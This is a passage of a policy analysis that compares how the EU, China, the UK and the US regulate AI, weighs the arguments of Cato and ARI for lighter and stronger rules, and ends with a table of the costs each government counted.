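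The delay saves companies money but leaves job applicants and students without the Act's protections for another 16 months, which is part of the rollback that EDRi objected to. Some of the effect will outlast the delay, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. A later deadline lets more systems qualify for this exemption and gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving their products.

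Lawmakers made one part of the Act stricter. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers general image generators that can easily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. It prevents a serious harm while restricting few uses that people would miss.

The Omnibus relaxes the EU's rules on how employers and schools use AI more than its rules on the models that could cause a catastrophe. It leaves frontier developers' main duties in place, so they must still assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The strictest EU duties start at 10²⁵ calculations in training, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. On the May estimates, about 18 models were above the EU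 threshold, compared with three above the Californian one.

### China and the United Kingdom

China's stated policy, set out in its 2023 rules for generative AI services, is to give equal weight to development and security. Under the rules, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and no service may produce content that threatens the state. The rules do not cover companies or laboratories that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they can delay a product without slowing the research behind it.

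The government also softened the rules before adopting them. The first draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is nearly impossible for a large model. Under the final version, they have to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. Much of the "security" in these rules is political control, so a Chinese company can spend heavily on compliance without reducing the risk that humans lose control of AI.

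On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported. If the standards also apply during model training, they could slow development in a way that the 2023 rules do not. Nobody can estimate the cost until the government publishes a draft.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Under a 2023 policy, existing regulators apply a common set of principles in their own fields, such as medicines and finance. The government elected in 2024 promised to seek binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still relies mainly on AISI's testing and research. This approach costs public money but causes little delay, because AISI cannot hold back a release.

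The weakness of Britain's approach is that it depends on the cooperation of companies and governments abroad. AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and days later the American directive barred foreign nationals from using the model. A British law could not have restored access, but it could have given Britain a way to act if AISI found a serious danger and the developer released the model anyway.

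### The cases for lighter and for stronger rules

Supporters of lighter rules can point to what American officials did with very little formal power. After the June directive, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warned that AI companies would have to keep watching for "creative" uses of old laws, and doubted that export controls were meant to cover AI models. Londono argued in a November piece for Cato that a light-touch law could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A government that can recall a popular product over a minor flaw will sometimes do so for bad reasons, and investors and developers may avoid useful projects for fear of a recall.

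*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. No American law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. ARI wants the government to set compulsory standards, have independent experts check them and follow a clear procedure for stopping a dangerous release. It would accept Congress overriding state laws only if the national law met these conditions, and only on the same narrow subject.

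CSIS also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Only three of the seven companies it covers reported substantial tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A duty to test would require little change from those three, so the cost to careful companies could be low, though the other four would have to change a lot.

Both sides object to officials who act without published standards, and even some people in the industry now miss the kind of regulation they had under President Biden, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A law with clear tests, a deadline and a right of appeal would answer much of Cato's complaint about June, but it would not settle whether the government should be able to keep a model off the market because it judges the company's precautions inadequate. ARI's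 argument is stronger for the few models that could help someone kill thousands of people, because compensation cannot undo those deaths. For most other AI products, Cato's concern about lost innovation deserves more weight.

The public favours AI safety rules, at least in the abstract. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The survey predates Mythos and the June withdrawals, and Gallup did not ask how much delay people would accept or what they would give up. Someone who supports rules that cause a month's delay might well oppose rules that hold back a new medicine for two years. More recently, Conner has seen growing distrust of AI, much of it directed at data centres.

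### Which costs each government counted

| Decision | Costs that officials named | Estimate in money | Largest cost left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's veto and SB 53 | Harm to innovation, false sense of security | None in the veto message | The protection lost with audits and the ban on risky releases |
| American order and export controls | Burdens on developers, the lead over China, cyberattacks | None in the order | Losses to users and allies when models disappear |
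| EU Digital Omnibus | Compliance costs, legal uncertainty | Up to €429.5 million a year saved, for the original proposal | Harm that the postponed rules might have prevented |
| China's 2023 rules | Threats to development and to state security | None in the rules | Delay to products, and the risk from models not offered to the public |
| British testing without a general law | Burdens on business, public spending | £66 million a year for AISI | The risk from a developer that ignores AISI's findings |

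The money column is mostly empty, and its figures cover paperwork and public budgets. It omits the cost of delayed benefits and the savings from attacks that testing prevents, either of which could be far larger than the sums in the table.

Some of these omissions favour looser rules and others favour stricter ones. The EU counted what companies would save but not what the public might lose, which made the case for relaxing its rules look stronger. The American government restricted two models without publishing an estimate of what their users would lose, which made a ban look less harmful than it was. Officials could have produced at least a rough range in both cases, starting with complaints about hiring software in the EU and, at the Commerce Department, with the number of people who used Fable 5 each day.
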